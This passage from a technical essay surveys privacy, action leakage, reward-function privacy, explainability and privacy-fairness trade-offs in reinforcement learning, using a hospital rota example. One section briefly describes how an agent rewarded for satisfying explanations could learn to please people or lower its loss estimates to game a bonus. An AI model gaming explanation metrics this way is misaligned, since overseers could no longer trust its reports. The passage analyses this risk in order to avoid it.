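Only the term on the right depends on privacy, and it hardly grows with the number of episodes. With four times as many patients, the other term doubles. Vietri and colleagues also prove that every jointly private learner has worst-case regret at least on the order of $\sqrt{HSAT} + SAH/\varepsilon$, so no algorithm can eliminate the privacy term from this worst-case regret.

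The proof of their upper bound is flawed because it omits an error between the noisy estimates and the true values, according to *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2021). That paper gives its own bounds for joint and local privacy, with a better dependence on the number of states.

The known regret bounds are worse when an environment has too many states to enumerate. The 2026 algorithm by He and Zhou scores a set of candidate value functions and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. It picks a new function only once per batch of episodes, because each update that uses a patient's data uses up some of her privacy budget. The privacy term in their regret bound grows as $K^{3/5}/\varepsilon^{2/5}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes, while the ordinary term grows as $\sqrt{K}$. Ignoring all other factors, the privacy term is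 about 4,000 after a million episodes and the ordinary term is 1,000. The bound on average regret per episode still tends to zero, but the privacy term makes up a growing share of it.

For environments with a linear structure, *Towards Optimal Differentially Private Regret Bounds in Linear MDPs* (2025) reports a bound in which the privacy term is again the smaller one. He and Zhou report finding fundamental gaps in recent claims of improved bounds for linear problems, so it seems wise to wait for an independent check of this bound.

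When the policy is a neural network, private algorithms usually add the noise to the gradient. He and Zhou (2025) average the gradients from a batch of new patients, add Gaussian noise and update the policy. The noise is inversely proportional to both the batch size and the privacy budget. Each patient contributes to only one update, so her privacy loss doesn't accumulate across updates.

To bring the gradient within $\alpha$ of zero, where no small change to the policy helps much, the method needs on the order of $1/\alpha^4 + \sqrt{d}/(\alpha^3\varepsilon)$ patients, where $d$ is the number of parameters. He and Zhou describe the privacy cost as a lower-order term. That is true as $\alpha$ shrinks with everything else fixed, but with a million parameters and a budget of 1, the privacy term is the smaller one only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. (This ignores constants, which could move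 the threshold a good deal.)

*Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) reports more encouraging results in practice, with a limited loss of performance on deep reinforcement learning benchmarks at realistic privacy budgets. It balances the noise against how far the policy may move in one update. However, the strength of the protection depends heavily on which budgets count as realistic. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) trains language models with a main budget of 8, where the formula permits that factor of nearly 3,000. Actual attacks may achieve much less than the formula permits, but the guarantee does not rule out stronger ones.

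### What one shift gives away

A manager could write a rule, without using any records, that gives light shifts to every ill nurse and no well ones. The training data would be perfectly private, but anyone who read the rota could see who is ill. Joint differential privacy doesn't address this, because its guarantee to each person deliberately excludes the actions chosen for that person.

*Action leakage* is the information that an agent's visible actions give away about a sensitive variable. A common measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which seeing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty. For an action $a$ and a sensitive variable $u$, it is

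$$I(a;u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(u \mid a) - \log p(u)\big]$$

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose half the nurses are ill, so a colleague starts with one bit of uncertainty about each nurse's health. If ill nurses get a light shift with probability 0.9 and well nurses with probability 0.1, the colleague can guess a nurse's health correctly from her shift 90% of the time. After the colleague sees the shift, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the shift has leaked 0.53 bits.

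The formula for differential privacy can also apply to the same rule, with the nurse's health as the data and her shift as the output. A light shift is nine times as likely for an ill nurse as for a well one, so the privacy parameter is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

| Chance of a light shift if ill | Chance if well | Share of light shifts that go to ill nurses | Leakage in bits | Privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ (with $\delta = 0$) |
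|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.53 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 0.005 | none is large enough |

Going from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 improves both measures, but ill nurses pay for it, because they now get a heavy shift four times as often. In the last row the measures disagree. Hardly anyone gets a light shift, so the average leakage is tiny, but each nurse who does get one is certainly ill. Mutual information averages over everyone, while the privacy parameter depends on the worst case. (A $\delta$ of 0.01 would let this rule pass even with $\varepsilon = 0$, which is why designers set $\delta$ well below one over the number of people.)

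The average also depends on how common the illness is. If only 1% of nurses are ill, the rule with 0.9 and 0.1 leaks 0.025 bits, but its privacy parameter is still 2.2. Seeing a nurse on a light shift then raises an observer's estimate of the chance that the nurse is ill from 1% to 8%. A limit on mutual information that looks strict may therefore still expose the few people who have a rare, stigmatized condition.

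### Training a policy to leak less

Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, train agents to earn as much reward as possible while keeping this leakage low. They assume an observer who sees one action and wants to know the sensitive variable at that moment. The observer can't see the state but knows the policy and the environment completely and has unlimited computing power. With $c_t$ as the limit at step $t$, the problem is

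$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(a_t; u_t) < c_t \ \text{ for every } t$$

They turn the limits into penalties with Lagrange multipliers, as in constrained reinforcement learning.

Deleting the sensitive variable from what the agent sees is simpler but can fail, because other variables may stand in for it. Suppose 90% of ill nurses and 10% of well nurses ask to avoid nights, and the agent sees these requests but not who is ill. If it gives light shifts to exactly those who asked, the rota leaks the same 0.53 bits as before. An agent that knows who is ill can detect the pattern and counteract it, for instance by giving more light shifts to well nurses.

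The penalty requires the probability that a nurse is ill given her shift. The agent can't calculate this from its policy alone, because it depends on all the situations that the policy leads to. Cundy and Ermon therefore train a second model, the *discriminator*, to predict the sensitive variable from the action. In each round, the agent runs its policy, the discriminator trains on the results, and the agent then updates the policy to raise the reward and make the discriminator's predictions less informative. Calculating this update requires a model of the environment, because earlier actions affect which states the agent reaches later. Cundy and Ermon also give a version that doesn't need such a model. This version limits what an observer could learn from all the actions and non-sensitive states together, which can be much stricter than necessary.

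The penalty for disclosure, unlike an ordinary reward, depends on how the agent treats everyone else, so the same action in the same state can have a high penalty under one policy and none under another. For example, suppose policy C gives light shifts to exactly the ill nurses and policy D gives them to exactly the well ones. Each policy leaks a full bit. If the agent secretly tosses a coin for each nurse to decide which policy to follow, ill and well nurses get light shifts equally often and the leakage is zero. Under any fixed reward, this mixture would score the average of C and D, so if each policy had a penalty of 1, the mixture would too.

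### Buying a VPN and other experiments

In Cundy and Ermon's main test, a virtual assistant connects its owner to websites for ten steps. The owner has one of four internet addresses. Each address has a matching server that gives a reward of 1 per connection, while the other servers give 0.5. The assistant can also use one step to set up a VPN, after which every server gives 0.9.

Without a penalty, the assistant always chose the matching server and so disclosed the address completely. The leakage was 1.38 nats, and the maximum is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. With the penalty, it bought the VPN at once and then always used the same server, which cut the leakage to 0.0047. This is the best private policy, with a total reward of 8.1 instead of 10. Always using one server without the VPN would be just as private but would earn only 6.25 on average, so planning ahead about halved the reward lost to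 privacy.

Cundy and Ermon compared this with an earlier form of Q-learning that adds noise for differential privacy. At the highest noise level they tried, that agent leaked 0.11 and earned a reward of 7.5. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier method protects the reward function and isn't designed to hide the owner's address, but it shows that adding random noise works less well than planning actions to hide the address.

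The other experiments show some weaknesses. In one, the agent steers a particle towards the centre of a plane while hiding one of the particle's two coordinates. The discriminator assumed that the hidden coordinate follows a bell curve. The leakage fell to zero by the discriminator's estimate, but a more flexible estimate showed it rising again in later steps, as the coordinate's distribution moved away from a bell curve. The worst-case guarantee applies to the true mutual information, and an agent trained against a weak discriminator may have learned only to hide information from that discriminator.

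If the designer limits what an agent's actions reveal at only some steps, the agent can still reveal private information at others. In a test with a delivery service, a heavy penalty on the first step led the agent to treat two groups of customers identically, even though this lowered its reward. Its next action, which was not penalized, revealed a great deal about which group a customer belonged to.

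In a simulation of food assistance, the agent decided each year whether to support households whose starting incomes came from the records of 5,304 people in Washington, D.C. The sensitive variable was race, which correlates with income. The trained policy removed the leakage without greatly changing the final incomes, partly by making some decisions at random instead of cutting off support exactly at the poverty line. (For one-step decisions, Cundy and Ermon show that zero leakage amounts to demographic parity.)

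A limit on what each action reveals also does little to limit what a month of shifts reveals. Suppose a nurse stays ill or well for 20 shifts, and each shift is light with probability 0.6 if she is ill and 0.4 if she is well. From one shift, a colleague can guess which she is correctly 60% of the time. From 20 shifts, by checking whether more than half were light, he is right about 81% of the time, and the combined privacy parameter has risen from 0.41 to 8.1. Cundy and Ermon recognise that an observer may see all the actions and discuss limits for that case, but the limit has to cover everything the observer sees, which for a rota on a noticeboard is the whole month.

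In *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Bu and Fu, 2024), the agent maximises an observer's remaining uncertainty about a secret, such as whether the final state belongs to a certain set, while keeping its return above a minimum. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this uncertainty doesn't accumulate step by step as rewards do, and gives an example where a policy with some memory hides the secret better than one that uses only the current state.

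### Recovering the reward function

Sometimes the agent's goal is itself secret. A shop's recommendation agent may have a reward built from one customer's ratings, and a rival shop or other outsider could try to infer the ratings from the recommendations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by searching for a reward function under which the observed policy would be optimal.

*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on policies from eight differentially private algorithms. The agents crossed 24 small grid maps with a goal, holes and patches of high reward, under nine privacy budgets from 0.1 to infinity, with ten runs for each combination. If private training had protected the rewards, the reconstructions should have been worse at small budgets, but none of the four measures of error showed this trend. On some maps, the attack recovered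 the positions of obstacles and of the most rewarding areas.

The guarantee does not cover this information. It makes two reward functions hard to tell apart if the distance between them is at most 1. The reward functions for a map with the goal on the left and a map with the goal on the right can be much further apart than that, and a policy that reaches the goal has to move toward the side the goal is on.

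The experiment itself is open to some doubt, however. For two of the three families of algorithms, the noise setting was 94,229 at a budget of 0.1 and 1 at a budget of 10. Policies trained with so much more noise would probably be less informative, so the similar errors may partly mean that the attack, or the measure of error, was too crude to detect the difference.

Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, protect the reward function at an earlier stage, by adding noise to the rewards and then planning with the noisy version. No computation on a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee, so the guarantee also covers the policy, the agent's visible behaviour and any conclusion an observer draws from it, even if the observer uses an attack that has not been invented yet. With a privacy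 budget of 1.3, the agents lost as little as 5% of their total reward on average in simulations.

The guarantee again concerns small differences, although the result looks like the opposite of the finding by Prakash and colleagues. It applies to reward functions that differ in a single entry by no more than a fixed amount. If two functions differ in ten entries, the privacy budget is about 13, which allows the probabilities of an output to differ by a factor of more than 400,000. Benvenuti and colleagues even advise designers on how to choose rewards so that goals can still be told apart from places to avoid after noise is added. Their method can hide whether a customer gave a film three stars or four, but it probably cannot hide a broad preference, such as a love of westerns.

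*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) proposes a way to hide an agent's goal from observers. The designer defines an "anti-reward" that draws the agent away from the best routes, and the agent maximises it while keeping its return on the true reward above a threshold. Standard constrained methods can handle the anti-reward because it is an ordinary reward. But it is only a stand-in for privacy, since it rewards the agent for behaving oddly and doesn't measure what an observer learns.

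### Objective or condition

Action leakage can be an objective in the sense that training can reduce it and a designer can trade it against return. It doesn't fit into the vector reward as another per-step number, because it depends on the whole policy. The designer has to estimate it from many episodes and repeat the estimate whenever the policy changes. Privacy of the training data, by contrast, can only be a condition on the training procedure. The designer chooses a privacy budget and adds the noise it requires, and the agent can't improve the guarantee by acting differently.

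The two kinds of privacy can also conflict. To learn to hide illnesses, the agent in Cundy and Ermon's method needs training data that record who was ill, so reducing leakage from the rota creates sensitive records that also need protection.

A designer can still see the trade-off between return and differential privacy by treating each training procedure, rather than each policy, as an option. An outer loop trains one agent per privacy budget and measures its return. Suppose the rota agent fills 85 shifts at a budget of 1, 94 at a budget of 4 and 95 at a budget of 8. The hospital would probably choose 4, because doubling the budget fills only one more shift. *PrivORL* (2025) ran such a sweep at budgets of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, using a method that generates artificial training data from sensitive records. Performance tended to rise with the budget. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level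 Differential Privacy* compares budgets of 1, 4.23 and 8 by changing only the amount of noise.

The search also reduces privacy. PrivORL warns that tuning one of its settings requires repeated access to the sensitive data, which weakens the overall guarantee. For someone who saw all three of the hospital's policies, the combined privacy budget would be 13. Even if the hospital published only one, its choice would reflect what it had learned from the others. The hospital can avoid this by drawing the curve with simulated or public records and using the real ones only for the final training run.

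The hospital also can't move along this curve after publishing a policy, as it could by switching between policies trained for different weights. If it publishes a policy with a privacy budget of 8 and later decides the budget should have been 1, it can train a new policy, but anyone who kept a copy of the old one can go on studying it.

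## Transparency as a by-product and as an objective

Publishing the rota agent's policy doesn't make it transparent, because a nurse can't tell from a neural network's parameters why she got the Christmas Eve shift. Mannion and colleagues think separate objectives are a huge advantage here. When someone asks why an agent with a single reward chose an action, the only answer is that it had the highest expected reward. An agent with several objectives can list the expected outcome of each option on every objective, and the user can check that the chosen option is best under her utility function.

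### Explaining one choice

Suppose the agent scores two draft rotas from 0 to 10 on each objective, and the hospital weights staffing at 0.6 and evenness at 0.4.

| | Staffing | Evenness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rota 1 | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Rota 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Weighted difference | +1.8 | −0.8 | +1.0 |

Rota 1 wins because it gains 1.8 points from better staffing and loses only 0.8 on evenness. With a single reward, the nurses would see only the difference of 1.0. The breakdown lets them object in two ways. They can argue that the agent overrates the staffing of rota 1, which would change the result if the correct score were below 7.3. Or they can accept all the scores and argue that the hospital cares too little about evenness, since rota 2 would also win if the weight on staffing were below 0.4.

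Hayes and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a robot that breaks a vase. If the robot has a single reward, its owner might learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, she might learn that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. She can then decide whether the robot overestimated that risk or gave too much weight to a harmless bump.

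Researchers first used *reward decomposition*, which splits rewards into components, to speed up learning. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues) then used the components to explain what a program had learned, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea for reinforcement learning agents in general. To compare two actions, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the agent's reward estimates for one from its estimates for the other, component by component, and draw the differences as bars.

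A chart with many bars is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter explanation. It keeps the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and the fewest disadvantages that show why each of those advantages is necessary. Suppose a rota agent with seven objectives gives a shift to one nurse instead of another, with gains of 6, 4, 1 and 1 and losses of 7, 1 and 1. The losses total 9, so the gain of 6 isn't enough, but adding the gain of 4 brings the total to 10, which is. Without the gain of 4, the loss of 7 alone would outweigh the gain of 6. The short explanation therefore has three bars (6, 4 and −7) instead of seven.

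### What the bars predict

Each bar is a forecast of future reward, and its meaning depends on how the agent learned it. In an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), each component learns its forecast as if it alone will choose all later actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA on a small grid where an agent stood directly below a treasure, and taking the treasure would end the episode. One component's forecast assumed the agent would fetch the treasure later, and another's assumed it would fetch a gold bar later. Waiting therefore appeared to yield both, and the agent repeatedly walked into a wall until the episode ended.

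Juozapaitis and colleagues update every component using the same next action, the one with the highest total estimated value across components. The vector Q-learning in an earlier section does the same when the utility function is a weighted sum. They prove that, if the estimates are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, each component's estimate converges to the best policy's expected return on that component.

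The bars also helped them find faults that a single total would have hidden. In a simulated moon landing, the reward included *shaping rewards*, which guide a learner towards the goal, for instance by giving points for being closer to the landing pad. The bars showed that these rewards governed almost every decision, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Some agents also predicted a positive total from components that could only subtract points, which the team traced to the optimisation method amplifying small early errors.

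In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extend the approach to a broad class of actor-critic methods (the family that includes PPO) and use it to help designers find out why learning fails.

### Tests with users

Developers who can spot a fault in an optimiser are not typical users. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted its move at 14 points. After each prediction, one group saw reward bars, another saw *saliency maps* (which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates), a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions.

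People who had seen the bars, with or without the maps, gave significantly better descriptions than people who hadn't. But when each group was compared separately with the control group, only the group that saw both the bars and the maps did significantly better. The bars also showed that the agent predicted penalties for attacking its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had learned its estimates while it still made random moves. Only eight participants noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

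Better descriptions didn't lead to better predictions. Prediction accuracy didn't improve over the 14 decisions, and at three of them the group given both kinds of explanation did worst while the control group did best. Some participants given both tried to take everything into account and found it confusing, while people in the control group managed with simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". A nurse who can describe the rota agent accurately may therefore still be unable to predict next month's shifts.

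In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. They then asked people an easier question, which was to identify which of two goals each agent prioritized. The driving simulation had 127 participants and Pacman had 159. Some saw reward-decomposition bars for selected moments, while others watched short videos. In both environments, participants who saw the bars gave significantly more correct answers.

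The results were weaker when an agent's priorities were close, as with a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. When the bars accompanied moments at which the choice of action mattered a lot, 55% of answers were correct, compared with 44% for bars at randomly chosen moments and 18% to 26% for videos. A random guess would be right a third of the time, because participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent. Despite their greater accuracy, participants who saw the bars were no more confident or satisfied than those who watched videos of important moments.

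Septon and colleagues write that the bars reflect the agent's true decision-making policy. This is true of its choices, because the agent picked the action whose bars had the highest sum. But they trained their agents with HRA, so the bars may have poorly predicted the rewards the agents went on to collect. The study shows that people can read an agent's priorities from the bars, but not that they can predict the consequences of its actions.

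### What a breakdown leaves out

A breakdown by objective shows that the agent predicts a staffing score of 9 for rota 1, but not why the network computed 9 rather than 7. It also covers only the objectives that the designer wrote down. If the agent has no objective for Saturday nights, the breakdown will not show that the same nurse always works them.

Bars are also harder to interpret when the utility function isn't a weighted sum. Suppose the hospital multiplies the two scores, so that rota 2 gets 30 and rota 1 gets 27. How much of the 3-point difference comes from each objective depends on which score is changed first. Starting from rota 1, changing the staffing score first lowers the product by 9, and then changing evenness raises it by 12. Changing evenness first raises the product by 18, and then changing staffing lowers it by 15. A priority order is much easier to explain, because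 a single objective decides each comparison.

Random choices also limit what can be explained. In the delivery example, the employer can use the averages to explain to a worker why it tosses a coin, but not why he, rather than his colleague, went without a bonus this week.

When the agent learns several policies, the user also has to understand the choice between them. Two hundred Pareto-optimal policies make 19,900 pairs, each with its own set of bars. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a network that outputs the parameters of a new policy for every set of weights on the objectives, so the user can choose from a continuum. She gets a closer match to her preferences, but no one can inspect all the policies.

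In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) group the policies in such sets to make them easier to understand. They group them by both returns and behaviour, because policies with similar returns can act differently. A planner can then study a few groups instead of every policy. They report better groupings than a standard clustering method in four environments, though a better grouping doesn't guarantee that planners understand it. Fairness rules can also shorten the list of policies, as Lorenz dominance did for the transport lines in Xi'an.

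A dial for the weights is simpler still, but only if it works as labelled. The Snake agent described earlier tended to do the reverse of what the dial indicated for one objective, so users who trusted the dial would have misunderstood the agent.

### Policies small enough to read

A designer who wants training itself to produce an understandable agent needs a numerical measure of transparency, and the size of the policy is an obvious choice. A *decision tree* chooses an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a nurse has already worked four nights. If each decision takes at most three questions, the whole tree has at most seven, and the hospital could post it on a noticeboard. If each decision takes up to ten, the tree can have as many as 1,023. A nurse could still follow the questions that led to her own shift, but she couldn't take in the whole policy.

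Decision trees are awkward to train directly, because adding or removing a question changes the policy abruptly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a neural network first and then fit a tree that imitates it. The tree has to match the network most closely in states where a wrong action would reduce the return most. Their tree played the video game Pong perfectly, so it lost no return, but its input was a short list of positions and speeds instead of the raw screen. With hundreds of nodes, the tree was small enough for a computer to check certain properties of the policy, which was their main aim, but too large for a person to read through.

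*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) uses short programs instead of trees to represent policies. In a car-racing simulator, the programs drove slower laps than a neural network but steered more smoothly and performed better on tracks not used in training. A simple policy can therefore lose return in the training environment and regain some of it in other environments.

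A designer can subtract a penalty for each question from the tree's score instead of fixing the tree's size in advance. Suppose trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions fill 85, 92, 95 and 96 shifts a month. If the penalty is half a shift per question, the tree with 7 questions scores highest, at 88.5. If it is a fifth of a shift, the tree with 15 questions scores highest, at 92. The penalty has no natural value, so the hospital may prefer to compare all four trees directly. It would then see that cutting the tree from 31 questions to 7 means filling four fewer shifts a month.

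The number of questions is only a rough measure of how hard a tree is to understand. "Is 0.3 times her nights plus 1.7 times her weekends above 4.2?" counts as one question, and so does a question about the output of a neural network. Training an agent to use fewer questions can therefore encourage more complicated ones. The designer can prevent this by listing the permitted questions before training, but this may reduce return further.

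Even a truly simple model helps people with only some tasks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who saw a model with few inputs and visible weights were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when it was right. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who couldn't. The model was not a reinforcement learning agent, but a ward manager could similarly check the rota tree's arithmetic and forget to ask whether the rota makes sense.

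### Behaviour with a guessable purpose

People can sometimes understand an agent without seeing its policy, because its actions make its purpose obvious. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines a robot's movement as *legible* if an observer can quickly and confidently infer its goal, and as *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

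Suppose a delivery robot is heading for one of two beds, both 4 metres ahead, one 2 metres to the left and the other 2 metres to the right. The robot can move only forwards or sideways, and its destination is the right-hand bed. An imaginary observer starts by giving each bed a 50% chance of being the destination, then divides a bed's odds by about 2.7 for every metre that the robot's path adds to the shortest route to that bed.

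| Route | Length | Observer's probability for the right-hand bed after 1, 2 and 4 metres | Average over the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, then right | 6 metres | 50%, 50%, 50% | 64% |
| Right, then forwards | 6 metres | 88%, 98%, 98% | 97% |

The second route is much easier to interpret and no longer than the first. A designer who puts return first and uses legibility only to break ties would get this route without losing any return. If equipment on the right-hand side slowed the robot by three seconds, she would have to decide how much delay to accept for a clearer route.

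The observer's probability depends only on the robot's path so far, so it can serve as an ordinary reward at each step, provided the state records the path. Action leakage, which measures nearly the opposite, can't serve as such a reward because its observer knows the whole policy. The observer's probability is simpler to calculate, but it relies on a fixed assumption about how people interpret movements, and the agent will exploit any error in that assumption.

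Dragan and colleagues tested this with people, who could tell the robot's goal sooner from legible movements than from predictable ones. In a follow-up, *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa limit how far the robot may exaggerate its movements, because beyond a certain point they look strange and people become less sure where the robot is going.

Within that limit, legibility is therefore a fairly good measure of whether people understand a robot's goal, but it doesn't measure whether they understand the reasons for that goal. A nurse can see at once that the robot is heading for the right-hand bed without knowing why that bed comes first. The measure is of little use for the rota agent, because a night shift on 24 December looks the same whether the agent assigned it to fill a gap or to even out the tallies.

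### Leaving transparency out of the reward

Reward bars are informative because training adjusts them only to predict rewards more accurately. If the hospital also rewarded the agent whenever nurses were satisfied with its explanations, the agent would learn to please the nurses whether or not it informed them. Septon and colleagues found that people who understood the agents better were not consistently more satisfied. A bonus for bars that show little loss of evenness would be just as risky, because the agent could get it either by sharing nights more evenly or by only lowering its estimate of the loss.

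Even without such shortcuts, a measure becomes less reliable as people select for it. Suppose a test score equals a policy's true clarity plus a random error, and both are normally distributed across policies with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the hospital tests 10 policies and keeps the one that scores highest, its score will be about 5 points too high on average. With 1,000 policies, it will be about 11 points too high. Training can be worse than picking from a list, because it creates new policies to suit the test.

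A similar argument applies to the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of them is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

If the reward leaves out transparency, nothing in training makes the agent easier to understand. The hospital can still require a decision tree with a few permitted questions before training starts, much as it would fix a privacy budget. Afterwards it can test whether nurses can predict the next rota, but a good result becomes weaker evidence of transparency each time the hospital retrains the agent in response to a poor one.

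## Conflicts between the requirements

A hospital may not be able to get an agent that schedules staff so that night shifts are shared fairly and no ward is ever left unstaffed, while also hiding who is ill and explaining its choices. Some pairs of requirements are logically incompatible, so no algorithm can meet both. Others trade off, and the hospital can measure how much of one it gives up for more of the other. Sometimes a conflict arises only because a measure is crude or data are missing, and it disappears when the measure is refined or the data are collected.

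Most of the evidence comes not from reinforcement learning but from studies of *classifiers*, programs that sort people into categories such as "hire" and "reject". Even for classifiers, *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues, 2023) describes some studies that report a trade-off between privacy and fairness and others that find the two support each other. Part of the disagreement seems to depend on where the designer adds noise to protect privacy. Adding noise during training often hurts small groups, but adding it to the personal details a program uses to make decisions can make those decisions more equal.

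### Private, fair and useless

Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, proves that no training procedure for classifiers can be private, always fair and useful. The theorem assumes differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ and any finite privacy budget, and requires every classifier the procedure might return to be at least approximately fair, whatever population the data describe. Such a procedure can return only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer.

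The proof starts from a classifier that the procedure might return for one population. When $\delta = 0$, a small change to the data can lower the probability of returning this classifier only by a limited factor, so the probability can't fall to zero. A chain of small changes can turn any population into any other, so the procedure might return the same classifier for every population, and the classifier has to be fair in all of them.

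A classifier that isn't constant can't be fair on every population. It must accept some person from one group and reject some person from the other. There could be a population in which everyone has the same recorded features as one of these two people, nearly all who match the rejected person are qualified, and nearly all who match the accepted person are not. The classifier is grossly unfair on that population, so the procedure can never return it.

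Privacy and fairness alone don't conflict here, since a company that rejects every applicant satisfies both. The theorem also depends on requiring the procedure to always return a fair classifier. With a privacy budget of 0.1, changing 1,000 records one at a time can lower a classifier's probability by a factor of up to $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. A procedure with a $10^{-43}$ chance of returning an unfair classifier violates Agarwal's condition, but applicants would never notice the difference.

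Privacy and fairness can be combined if the guarantees are weaker. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, give an efficient algorithm that is private and, with high probability, approximately fair, while remaining useful. They also claimed that privacy rules out exactly equal error rates in some cases, but Agarwal found a mistake in the proof and repaired the result by proving a stronger one. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, present two algorithms that combine privacy with *equalised odds*, which requires every group to have the same acceptance rate among qualified people and the same acceptance rate among unqualified people. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that these algorithms don't contradict the impossibility result, because they allow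 a positive $\delta$.

For a company that can accept a tiny chance of failure, the impossibility becomes a trade-off, which Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, describes as a three-way frontier between privacy, fairness and usefulness. *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) bounds one part of the cost. Its method starts from classifiers that are already private and adjusts them towards equal acceptance rates. The expected gap in those rates is at most

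$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon_0} + \frac{1}{N\varepsilon_1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of records multiplied by a constant, and $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are the privacy budgets for two estimates that the adjustment needs. With $N = 1{,}000$ and both budgets at 1, the terms that depend on the privacy budgets add up to 0.002 and the remaining term is 0.032, so most of the permitted gap does not depend on the budgets.

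Agarwal's theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The first half of the proof works for any training procedure, so with $\delta = 0$ a procedure that must always return a fair policy can return only policies that are fair in every environment. But some of these policies are useful. For example, an agent that always gives the next night shift to the available nurse who has worked the fewest nights shares the burden reasonably well in any hospital, because it responds to the tallies it sees instead of relying on what it learned from old records.

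### When fairness alone removes the accuracy

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) show in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that requiring equal opportunity can make a classifier useless even without a privacy condition. The table restates one of their examples using 160 job applicants.

| Group | Record | Applicants | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weak | 60 | 27 |
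| 1 | strong | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | weak | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | strong | 40 | 32 |

A company that hires everyone makes the right decision for 104 applicants, or 65%. If it rejects the 60 people with weak records in group 1, it is right about 110. But it then hires only 15 of the 42 qualified people in group 1 and all 62 in group 2, which violates equal opportunity. It could even this out by rejecting people in group 2 as well, but at least three quarters of them are qualified, so it would lose more correct decisions there than it gained in group 1. Hiring everyone is therefore the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity.

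The conflict is unavoidable with these records because the company can't tell which people with the same record are qualified. If a better test identified who was qualified, the company could hire exactly those 104 applicants, with perfect accuracy and perfect equal opportunity.

### Noise and small groups

Private training often reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 female nurses and 50 male nurses, and it protects their privacy by adding noise of about 1 to the number of nurses in each group who fell ill. The noise shifts the women's illness rate by about 0.05 percentage points and the men's by about 2 percentage points.

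Private training causes a further problem in neural networks because it usually *clips* gradients, which caps how far one person's data can push the network. Suppose 90 people in a majority each push a parameter up by 1, and 10 people in a minority each push it down by 9. The pushes cancel out and the parameter doesn't move. With a cap of 1, the total becomes $90 - 10 = 80$, and the parameter moves towards what suits the majority.

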